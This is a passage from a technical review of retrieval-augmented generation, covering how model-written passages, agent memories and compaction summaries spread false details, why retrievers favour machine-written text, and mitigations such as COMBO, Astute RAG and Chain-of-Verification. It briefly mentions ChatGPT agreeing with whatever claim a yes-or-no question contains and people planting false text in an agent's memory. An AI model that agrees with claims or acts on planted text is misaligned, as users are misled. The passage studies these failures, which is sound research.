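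For the question about *The Cardinal*, ChatGPT's imagined document would probably name Martin Ransohoff as the producer. It would also mention the film's title and production, so its embedding should still be close to that of an encyclopedia article on the film. That article names Otto Preminger, and the reader would see only the correct name. Gao and colleagues expect false details to matter little because an embedding compresses a whole passage into a fixed number of values, which loses much of the detail.

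On two sets of web searches, HyDE raised Contriever's nDCG@10 score from 44.5 to 61.3 and from 42.1 to 57.9. This metric scores a search out of 100 and rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. The true details in the passages may have helped enough to outweigh the false ones, so these gains don't show that the embedding discards false details.

In *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026) found that HyDE added an average of 87.2 terms to each query, 57.5 of which had no support in any document judged relevant. Their own method added 10.3 terms, of which 4.3 lacked support. Across four collections, their method scored 40.3 on average and HyDE scored 39.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The unsupported terms therefore seem to have done little harm,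 although the method also removed many supported terms that may have been useful. Searching with the question alone scored 41.0, so neither method helped on average.

### When a false detail misdirects the search

A false detail matters more when the search depends on it. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a question about an unnamed borough, which can be identified only by knowing where a studio shot the 1918 film *The Soul of Buddha*. Searching with the question alone returned passages about silent cinema and other 1918 films. One generated passage correctly named Fort Lee, New Jersey, and the search score rose by 39 points to 61.

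Another of the three generated passages mentioned Brooklyn. A version of the system without a reranker (a second model that checks the results against the question) then ranked a passage about Brooklyn above the one about Fort Lee. The reader did not receive the invented text, but it received a document chosen because of that text. Such a document can be accurate about Brooklyn and still lead to a wrong answer.

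Search depends heavily on proper names, so a wrong one can do more damage than other mistakes. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* using Query2doc, which adds a generated passage to the question. They divided the questions by whether the generator, Llama 3 8B, could answer them from memory. The table shows how much the added passage changed nDCG@10.

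| Retriever and collection | Generator could not answer | Generator could answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, Natural Questions | +7.4 | +9.4 |
| Contriever, Natural Questions | −2.3 | +2.5 |
| BM25, MS MARCO | −1.1 | +4.0 |
| Contriever, MS MARCO | −14.1 | −8.2 |

The passages were less useful in every row when the generator lacked the knowledge to answer. They still helped BM25 on Natural Questions in that case, so a passage can improve a search even if its answer is wrong. On MS MARCO, they made Contriever worse even when the generator had that knowledge.

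Abe and colleagues also compared question types, using BM25 on MS MARCO. When the generator lacked the answer, its passages did not improve searches for "what" and "who" questions but still improved those for "how" questions, whose answers seldom depend on a proper name. Rewording the question, which doesn't require the model to supply an answer, never gave worse results than using the original question in this comparison.

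Questions with more than one meaning cause a different problem, because HyDE's averaging assumes that the question has only one, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If several people share a name, a model will tend to write about the most famous. Abe and colleagues found that generated text generally helped, or at least did no harm, when the relevant documents concerned the most popular meaning, but became less useful as the meaning became rarer. The generated passage may be entirely true and still make the documents the user wanted harder to find.

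Self-written text helps stronger retrievers less. In Jaiswal and colleagues' experiments, HyDE improved BM25 on five of six collections, but it worsened SPLADE, a stronger retriever that learns which words matter, on five of the six.

### Whether the imagined document was imagined

A hypothetical document may improve a search because the model that wrote it has already learned the information the search is supposed to find. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, examined this in fact-checking, where a system must find evidence for or against a claim. For each claim, they checked whether the generated text contained a sentence that followed from the evidence in the answer key.

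It often did, with the share of such claims ranging from 27.6% to 83.5% across seven models, two methods and three collections. The next table shows how often HyDE, using GPT-4o-mini to generate text, found the right evidence in its first five results.

| Search and claims | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone, all claims | 26.8% | 55.1% |
| HyDE, all claims | 37.3% | 61.2% |
| HyDE, generated text contained the evidence | 40.0% | 68.4% |
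| HyDE, generated text did not contain the evidence | 23.4% | 50.8% |

HyDE did worse on the claims in the last row than a plain search did on all claims. Yoon and colleagues conclude that HyDE helped, on average, only when the model reproduced the evidence. But the first and last rows cover different sets of claims. Claims about obscure subjects are probably harder for any retriever, and a model is less likely to reproduce the evidence for them. A plain search on only the claims in the last row would show whether HyDE did harm there.

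The researchers call this knowledge leakage and suggest that it inflates HyDE's reported gains, because the models had probably seen the evidence in training. Leakage doesn't matter to a user if it leads to the right document, but the gains may be a poor guide to searches about recent or obscure subjects, where a model is less likely to know the answer and retrieval is most needed.

### Notes that an agent reads as fact

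HyDE discards its generated text after the search, but an agent usually keeps what it writes. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of systems in which a model decides when and what to retrieve, describe the agent's working memory as a set $M_t$ that grows at each step. In simplified form, the rule is

$$M_{t+1} = \begin{cases} M_t \cup \{o_t\} & \text{after a search that returns } o_t, \\ M_t \cup \{c_t\} & \text{after reasoning that reaches conclusion } c_t. \end{cases}$$

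The final answer depends on everything in the set. Retrieved documents and the agent's own guesses enter the set in the same way, and the rule does not record which is which. A developer can add labels, but the review lists the build-up of hallucinations among the main risks of such systems. Another survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), describes the error as assuming that a memory is accurate without checking it.

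Long tasks make the origin of a note harder to trace. When an agent's context gets too long, the system compacts it, replacing it with a summary from which the agent continues. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems. Most call for decisions and next steps as well as facts. Much of the resulting reasoning was not based on anything the agent had observed, and after compaction the agent could not distinguish its own plans from established facts.

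Most failed runs in that study followed a specific entry in the summary. This suggests that those entries caused the failures, but successful runs presumably follow their summaries too, and an agent that has already misunderstood its task will also write a bad summary.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found little sign that compaction itself lowers performance. For two models that can read a million tokens at once, starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no meaningful difference. Saving the full history to a file didn't consistently help either. Perhaps agents on these tasks could look up most of what they needed again, for example by rereading a program they were editing. An agent that has to rely on a remark from an old conversation may not be able to look it up again.

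### How a guess becomes a record

Some assistants permanently store short facts about a user or a task. A model extracts these facts from conversations and can lose important qualifications. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), the memory step turned a hedged remark into an unqualified statement, which the agent then acted on. In one test, the memory of an agent that approves expenses held an outdated budget figure that was too high, without its source, and the agent approved expenses that the real budget could not cover. Adding notes about uncertainty did not prevent the harmful decisions.

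The memory store can also save the assistant's own mistakes. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) wrote long conversations in which the assistant sometimes mentions a false memory that the user never confirms. In one, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark offered support. The user replies by mentioning Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark.

The test measures how many true facts each system stores and how many of the assistant's false remarks it ignores. The longer version adds a lot of irrelevant conversation.

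| Memory system | True facts stored | False remarks ignored | True facts stored, longer version | False remarks ignored, longer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 44.9% | 81.9% | 28.9% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 51.8% | 53.0% | 36.9% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 56.8% | 3.2% | 87.7% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 80.8% | 6.2% | 85.4% |

Mem0 ignored most false remarks in the longer version, but also missed nearly all the true facts. MemOS stored the most true facts and accepted the most false remarks. So the systems that best resisted false memories seem to have done so mainly by storing little. The conversations were artificial and contained planted errors, so these rates don't show how often real assistants make such mistakes.

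### From a false record to a wrong answer

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) traces planted errors from an assistant's memory to its answers. The assistant holds long conversations about text and images and stores a record of each turn. In one illustrative failure, a record mislabels a photograph of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user later asks for pictures of frangipani, the assistant finds the record, cites it and returns the wallflower.

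For the main test, the researchers chose questions that the assistant had answered correctly. They had a model rewrite the relevant records to state a plausible wrong value, then let the rest of the conversation run. As a control, they repeated the process with records in which only the order of the sentences had changed. The control separates the effect of the error from random variation between runs.

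Of the 133 wrong values, 80% were still in memory at the end of the conversation. The assistant gave a wrong answer in 45% of cases, compared with 2% in the control. It quoted the altered record as evidence in 97% of those wrong answers. Removing the fact led to fewer wrong answers than falsifying it (28%, compared with 3% in the control).

A wrong value did the most harm when nothing else in the memory held the fact, raising the failure rate by 68 percentage points. The increase was 10 points when another record or a stored image supported the right answer. By contrast, in the conflict test with Wikipedia passages, GPT-4 usually followed its own wrong passage even when a correct one was beside it. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but an assistant's records are all written in a similar form, so the false record would have had little advantage in completeness or fit to the question.

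Errors in writing records are only one cause of wrong answers. In a smaller version of the assistant, without planted errors, Jiang and colleagues traced each of 394 failures to the step where it began. Errors in writing or updating records caused 28% of the failures, failure to retrieve the right records caused 34%, and mistakes in using sound evidence caused 38%.

### Records that shape later records

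If an agent stores an answer based on a false record, the new record may be false too. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe this problem in agents that turn past attempts into general lessons. A faulty lesson influences the next attempt, and the agent then derives another faulty lesson from the result. The error can therefore persist even if the agent stops using the original lesson.

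A simple model shows how far such a cycle can go. Suppose an agent consults one stored record at random for each task and stores its answer as a new record. It makes a mistake with probability $b$ after reading a true record and $c$ after reading a false one. If $e$ is the share of false records, the next record is false with probability $b(1-e) + ce$. In the long run, the share settles at

$$e^{*} = \frac{b}{1 + b - c}.$$

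If the agent makes a mistake 5% of the time after reading a true record and 45% of the time after reading a false one, the share of false records settles at about 8%. If the second rate is 90%, the share settles at 33%. The store becomes entirely false only if the agent always makes a mistake after reading a false record. Real agents retrieve related records instead of random ones, so errors could become much more common in some subjects than in others.

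*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested the effect of faulty records on a driving agent that retrieved records of its past runs to use as examples. Whichever strategy it used for adding new records, the agent performed worse from the start than a version that retrieved correct runs instead.

People can also plant false text in an agent's memory or in the pages it searches. But *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) points out that a store can fill with errors even when nobody tampers with it.

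### Machine-written pages in search results

Retrieval is supposed to give a question-answering model information from outside itself. It is less certain to do so if the collection includes text written by language models, because a retrieved page could repeat an error the model has also learned.

Retrievers can make such pages more prominent. In 2023, Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers, which compare texts by their embeddings, ranked machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, which they called source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with the same data, which pair each human passage with a Llama 2 rewrite. The passages came from SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, and NQ320K, a version of Natural Questions.

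Xion and Nejdl put both versions in one collection and calculated nDCG twice, counting only the human passages as relevant the first time ($H$) and only the machine-written ones the second time ($L$). Their measure of preference is the relative difference:

$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{H - L}{(H + L)/2} \times 100\%.$$

A positive value means that the retriever favours human text. The paper's formula divides by $H + L$, but the reported values match division by the average, as shown here.

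All four retrievers in the reproduction favoured machine-written text on both collections. They had all been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages labelled as relevant. To find out whether this training caused the preference, Xion and Nejdl tested Contriever before any such training and after training on different data. The table shows Contriever's relative difference for the top search result.

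| Contriever's further training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Human passages from the same collection | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Machine-written versions of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

On NQ320K, Contriever strongly favoured whichever kind of text it was trained on, human or machine-written. The pattern was weaker on SciFact, where Contriever favoured machine-written text even after training on human passages. Other retrievers also gave mixed results, and one still favoured human text after training on the machine-written version of NQ320K.

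*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. Its measure compares the shares of human-written and machine-written passages in the top five results, giving more weight to higher positions. It runs from −1, when all five are machine-written, to 1, when all five are human-written.

Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels. Their scores were negative, meaning they favoured machine-written passages, in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, and significantly so in 61. The strongest preference was −0.34, on a collection about COVID-19, where machine-written passages held 67% of the weighted places. On HotpotQA the scores were only about −0.02. The other retrievers had no consistent preference, though one of them, SimCSE, which was trained without relevance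 labels, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 collections.

After Huang and colleagues trained SimCSE and two other retrievers of this kind on MS MARCO, the number of negative scores rose from 16 to 38 out of 42. However, Contriever still favoured human text on two sets of web searches and had no significant preference on HotpotQA or DBpedia.

MS MARCO dates from 2016, before models like ChatGPT existed, so retrievers can't have learned this preference from text they wrote. Huang and colleagues attribute the preference to the relevance labels. Passages labelled as relevant tend to have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and to use slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will also score machine-written text higher.

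Perplexity alone explains little of the variation in the retrievers' scores. Across about 58 million query-document pairs, its correlation with those scores was between −0.02 and −0.03. When Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own encoders, the passage with lower perplexity in each pair got the higher score only about half the time, which is close to chance.

A training experiment gives stronger support to the wider explanation. A retriever learns by comparing relevant passages with irrelevant ones. When Huang and colleagues took the irrelevant examples from passages that were relevant to other queries, so that both groups had similar surface features, the average preference was only −0.023. When they took them from the whole collection, it was −0.109. The choice of examples also affected how well the retrievers found relevant documents, so the two versions differed in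 more than their preference for machine-written text.

These tests used machine-written passages meant to keep the originals' meaning. Ranking such a passage first does little harm to the answer, since readers usually do about as well with a faithful paraphrase. Pages that a model wrote from memory are more dangerous, because the same preference could rank their errors above an accurate human source. The tests also paired every human passage with a machine-written one, so they don't show how often machine-written pages reach the top of an ordinary web search.

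## What reduces the harm

The largest measured improvement comes from changing the retrieved text. When Li and colleagues rewrote the correct document to fit the question, Llama-3's accuracy on the Natural Questions conflicts rose from 19.4% to 77.4%. Other methods change how the reader model weighs its sources, how the generator checks its draft, or whether the generator writes a passage at all.

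### Better retrieved text

One simple change would be to stop cutting articles into fixed-length pieces. The truncation experiment suggests that ending each passage with a complete sentence wouldn't help much, so a retriever would need to return paragraphs or sections that make a complete point. The experiment cut only generated passages, so the gain from this change is unknown.

Jung, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity-Aware Evidence Compression for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to make the retrieved text more familiar to the reader. Their method, FaviComp, uses two models to write one short text. A compression model gets the question $q$ and five retrieved passages $D$, with an instruction to summarise them. The reader model gets only the question, with an instruction to write background from memory. Each new token is the one with the highest combined score:

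$$c_i = \arg\max_{c}\left[\alpha \log P_{\text{reader}}(c \mid q, c_{<i}) + (1-\alpha)\log P_{\text{comp}}(c \mid q, D, c_{<i})\right].$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the two models have equal weight. The formula penalises words to which the reader model assigns low probability, which lowers the text's perplexity for that model. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B as the reader.

| Text given to the reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
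|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 42.6 | 67.6 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary summary of them | 39.4 | 64.2 | 30.1 | 25.7 | 7.7 |
| Passage from memory | 32.3 | 59.7 | 22.7 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| FaviComp | 42.8 | 68.0 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 10.8 |

FaviComp clearly helped only on the last three collections, whose questions require facts from several documents. With the larger Mixtral-8x7B as the reader, FaviComp lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 46.3% to 43.6%.

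Familiar wording is probably not the main reason for the gains. Raising $\alpha$ above 0.5 mostly lowered perplexity further, but accuracy fell. FaviComp also beat other compression methods mainly on questions whose retrieved passages lacked the answer, which suggests that the reader's memory supplied missing facts. In one example, the retrieved text contained nothing about the magazine *Skeptic*, and the correct founding year, 1992, came from the reader's probabilities.

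The same mechanism can add a false fact. Suppose the compression model has an article on *The Cardinal* and gives "Preminger" a probability of 60% and "Ransohoff" 10%, while the reader gives them 5% and 70%. With equal weights, the summary uses the name whose two probabilities have the higher product. The product is 0.07 for Ransohoff and 0.03 for Preminger, so the summary names the wrong producer, and the reader isn't given the article that names the right one. Jung and colleagues used ordinary retrieval rather than planted conflicts, so their results don't show how often this happens.

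FaviComp shortens the retrieved text by a factor of 16 to 23, but it needs about twice the computation of an ordinary summary, and both models must use the same vocabulary. In a comparison by Li and colleagues across four collections, Llama-3-8B averaged 40.6% with the original passages, 42.7% with FaviComp and 45.6% with the researchers' own small rewriting model, which added only 0.02 seconds per question.

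### Pairing passages that agree

*Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that retrieved passages are usually true but may be off topic, while generated passages are on topic but may be false, so an answer supported by both is likely to be right. In one example, the question is who plays Charlotte in season 4 of *The Strain*. The retrieved passage names Rhona Mitra and the generated one names Alexandra Breckenridge. A model given both passages wrongly answered Breckenridge.

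The COMBO system scores every pairing of a generated passage with a retrieved one. A first classifier estimates the probability that the retrieved passage contains the evidence the question needs. If this is 50% or less, the pair scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a second classifier's estimate of the probability that the generated passage also contains correct evidence. COMBO then matches the passages to maximize the total score and gives the pairs to the reader model, highest-scoring first.

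No labelled examples existed for training the classifiers, so the researchers labelled pairs of retrieved and generated passages by how they changed a reader's answers. If the reader failed without the retrieved passage but succeeded with the generated one in its place, they labelled the pair consistent. If the retrieved passage let the reader answer correctly but adding the generated one made the answer wrong, they labelled the pair conflicting. The classifiers were right on 78% of the 150 pairs the researchers checked by hand.

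The reader, a model with 770 million parameters, trained on each collection with ten passages of each kind. Its exact-match scores were as follows:

| Passages given to the reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved only | 46.7 | 61.9 | 48.1 | 59.9 |
| Generated only | 40.3 | 67.8 | 51.5 | 42.6 |
| Both, unpaired | 52.7 | 74.2 | 51.1 | 61.6 |
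| Both, paired at random | 53.3 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Both, paired by COMBO | 54.2 | 74.6 | 53.0 | 61.6 |

Most of the gain over retrieval alone came from giving a trained reader model both retrieved and model-written passages. COMBO's pairing of the passages added between 0.4 and 1.9 points on the first three collections and nothing on HotpotQA.

Pairing helped more when the sources disagreed. Zhang and colleagues calculated a conflict rate for each question, the share of all possible pairs in which the retrieved passage contains the right answer and the generated one doesn't. On questions with a rate above 0.5, the reader scored 61.8 with retrieved passages alone, 56.6 with both kinds unpaired and 61.0 with COMBO. COMBO therefore recovered most of the loss caused by adding generated passages but didn't beat retrieval alone, although the paper describes it as consistently better under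 heavy conflict. This group contains only 1.6% of the questions, fewer than 200, so the 0.8-point gap means little. At conflict rates between 0.3 and 0.5, COMBO beat retrieval alone by five points or more.

Training also taught the reader to treat the two sources differently. In every pair, the generated passage came first and the retrieved one second. When the researchers shuffled that order, the score on the Natural Questions development set fell from 52.3 to 50.8, the largest drop from any change they tried. They think the fixed order lets the reader learn to rely on the second passage when the two conflict. This helps if retrieved passages are more often right, but it would reduce accuracy on subjects where the generator is more reliable.

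Training the reader on paired passages took 27% more time and 23% more memory than training it on unpaired ones. COMBO also needs the two classifiers, and small collections yield few examples for training them.

### Comparing groups of passages

*Astute RAG* requires no training, only instructions to the model. The model first writes a passage from memory, if it has anything reliable to add. The program labels each passage as coming from memory or retrieval. The model then groups the passages that agree, separates the groups that conflict and discards irrelevant text. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable one.

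In one example, the model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage it wrote itself named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved document seemed to support that answer. Four other retrieved documents named Jason Lee. Given the two groups of texts side by side, the model chose Lee, the correct answer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55.5% of about 1,000 questions correctly with retrieved passages, 53.6% when a generated passage was simply added, and 61.7% with Astute RAG. When its answers with and without retrieval conflicted and one was right, Astute RAG chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 53% for always trusting the better source. In the original conflict test, GPT-4 had done barely better than always trusting one source. Claude was a newer model and had ten retrieved passages per question, so Astute RAG's instructions may not account for the whole difference.

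Removing the source labels lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy only from 59.2% to 58.6%, so most of the benefit probably came from the grouping and comparison. The paper reports that the method adds less than 5% to the cost but depends on a model that follows instructions and reasons well.

Choosing one group causes errors when a question has several correct answers. "When was Michael Jordan born?" has one answer for the basketball player and another for the computer scientist. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested Astute RAG on such questions from the AmbigDocs collection, and on FaithEval questions that have one correct answer but come with some false documents. They compared it with putting all documents in one prompt and with their own debate method. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained every correct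 answer and no false one.

| Reader | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, Astute RAG | FaithEval, debate | AmbigDocs, one prompt | AmbigDocs, Astute RAG | AmbigDocs, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5 | 44.6 | 57.7 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 | 51.5 | 15.0 | 63.0 |

Astute RAG helped all three models when there was one correct answer and hurt all three when there were several.

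In the debate method, each copy of the model answers from a single document, so a well-written document can't distract from the others at first. Another call summarises the answers, and each copy may revise its own after reading the summary. With five or six documents and three rounds, this takes up to about 20 calls. The method also has trouble when ambiguity, false documents and irrelevant documents occur together, and its best score in that case was 34.4%. The false documents were mostly real pages with a name changed, so the study doesn't show how well debate would handle a passage that a model wrote around its own mistake.

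### Checking without the draft in view

A generator can also check its passage before a reader gets it. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had a model write a draft, write questions that test the draft's facts, answer them and revise the draft. In one example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York City. The model then answers "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" with Chicago, so the revised list omits her.

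If a model tends to repeat what it has already written, it should answer the checking questions better when it can't see the draft. The researchers tested this with the open model Llama 65B:

| Method | Wikidata lists | Wikipedia category lists | Short answers | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17 | 12 | 39 | 55.9 |
| Check with the draft in view | 29 | 15 | 46 | 60.8 |
| Check without the draft, all questions in one prompt | 36 | 21 | – | – |
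| Check without the draft, one prompt per question | 32 | 22 | 48 | 63.7 |
| One prompt per question, plus a comparison with the draft | – | – | – | 71.4 |

The list columns give the percentage of names that were correct. The short answers have F1 scores, and the biographies are scored by the percentage of facts that an automatic checker supported.

Hiding the draft during checking helped on all four tasks, as expected from the snowballing experiments. But on short answers, checking with the draft in view gave most of the gain. On biographies, the biggest improvement came from a further step, comparing the answer to each checking question with the draft. Apparently, a model can answer a checking question correctly and still fail to correct the draft unless it has to compare the two.

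The revisions also removed correct material. On the Wikidata lists, checking without the draft cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost a smaller share of their correct facts. They shrank from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3, and judging by the percentages, each lost nearly four unsupported facts and about half a supported one on average.

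Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions on the category lists, with 22% of names correct compared with 19%. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained.

All of these checks use the model's own memory, so they can catch an error only if the model answers differently when asked separately. ChatGPT wrongly named Ransohoff when asked directly who produced *The Cardinal*, and a checking question would probably get the same answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method can confirm wrong answers like this without outside data.

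Later results fit that concern. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested Chain-of-Verification with four models on scientific facts. Error rates fell from 21.7% to 18.8% for molecular formulas and rose from 5.8% to 6.0% for crystal structures. For formation energies, they fell from 31.3% to 29.5% when scored with a program corrected to read minus signs. The paper counts none of these changes as a real improvement. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that on reasoning tasks a second attempt without outside feedback can preserve errors or introduce new ones.

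Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest answering the checking questions with retrieved text instead. This would make the check more independent, but each question would need a search as well as a call to the model.

### Why the writer's confidence is a weak signal

Checking every statement by searching for evidence can take many calls. According to *EAVer* (2026), an earlier method called SAFE can need up to 13 for a single claim. *EAVer* trains a model to group related claims, search only for the groups it is uncertain about, and reuse the evidence it finds. The saving depends on how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors.

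A model's token probabilities are a poor guide to accuracy after the first error, because the model computes each later probability with the error already in its context. Its uncertainty rises at an unsupported claim and then quickly falls. Suppose a ten-token sentence contains one guess, a name at 40% probability, and nine other tokens at 95%. Its perplexity is about 1.15. A true sentence with all ten tokens at 85% has a perplexity of about 1.18, so the sentence with the guess looks slightly more certain. The next sentence about the same wrong person may not contain a guess.

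Bouke (2026) adds in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* that perplexity can't show whether the supplied evidence or the model's memory made a word probable. Sampling several answers has a related weakness, since it misses a false claim that the model repeats every time.

### Detection by a second model

A separate model can judge the passage without relying on the writer's confidence. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave an observer model a source text followed by a sentence that was meant to agree with it. They took the list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$ that represents the final full stop inside the observer and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate the probability that the source does not support the sentence:

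$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b).$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The observer reads the text only once and needs no access to the model that wrote it. On two collections of news articles, the probe's F1 scores were 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means it flagged every unsupported sentence and no others. On stories with a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, it scored 0.75.

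The news results are probably better than a working system would get, because the researchers had a GPT-4.1 model write the unsupported sentences on purpose, and these may be easier to recognise than a model's ordinary mistakes. The probe also tests only whether the source supports an answer. If the source is a generated passage that names Ransohoff, the answer "Ransohoff" counts as supported whether or not it is true. A hybrid system would have to use the retrieved text as the source and test the generated passage against it. The probe might then flag true statements because the retriever had missed the text that supports them.

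Bouke tested a method that needs no training, using sentences from ordinary model output that people had labelled. A second model scores each sentence $y$ with the source $c$ in its context and again without it:

$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log\frac{P(y_k \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})}{P(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})},$$

where $y_1$ to $y_m$ are the sentence's tokens.

A small gap between a sentence's probability with the source and without it suggests that the sentence did not come from the source. Given one supported and one unsupported sentence, the gap correctly identified the unsupported one 72% to 75% of the time, depending on the scoring model, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking a large model to judge each sentence was more accurate but took about 47 times as much computation as the smallest scoring model. The gap was least useful for short-answer questions, because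 a scoring model that has already learned the answer gives it a high probability with or without the source.

A reviewer with different training may also catch errors that the writer would repeat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews found 56.7% of the known errors when a different model did one of them, and 42.7% when the model that wrote the material did both. One model wrote all the material and the reviewers differed in ability, so part of the gain may come from a stronger reviewer.

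### Writing less

The standard generate-then-read prompt requires a background passage even when the model knows nothing useful. *Astute RAG* lets the model decline. With a limit of one passage, Claude wrote an average of 0.69 per question, so it wrote none for about three in ten questions. A higher limit raised the average to 1.24 passages, but accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 62.0%. The paper doesn't report whether Claude declined on the questions where its passage would have been wrong.

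A rough calculation shows when a generated passage is worth adding. Suppose the retrieved passage leads to the right answer with probability $r$ and the generated one with probability $p$, independently. In the Natural Questions conflicts, GPT-4 answered correctly 91% of the time when only its own passage was right, and wrongly 82% of the time when only the retrieved one was. Adding the generated passage then helps on average if

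$$0.91\,p(1-r) > 0.82\,r(1-p).$$

If retrieval is right half the time, the generator has to be right at least 47% of the time, and that threshold rises to about 78% if retrieval is right 80% of the time. So a model that reads passages the way GPT-4 did should write its own only when its memory is about as reliable as the search results.

The system also has to estimate $p$ for each question. One method samples several answers and abstains when they disagree. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) found that this reduced false answers but also made models abstain unnecessarily, especially models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The paper instead trains models to check their own answers, using examples built from TriviaQA.

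In closed-book answering, an unnecessary abstention leaves the user with no answer. An unnecessary abstention by the generator does less harm in a hybrid set-up, because the reader still has the retrieved passages.
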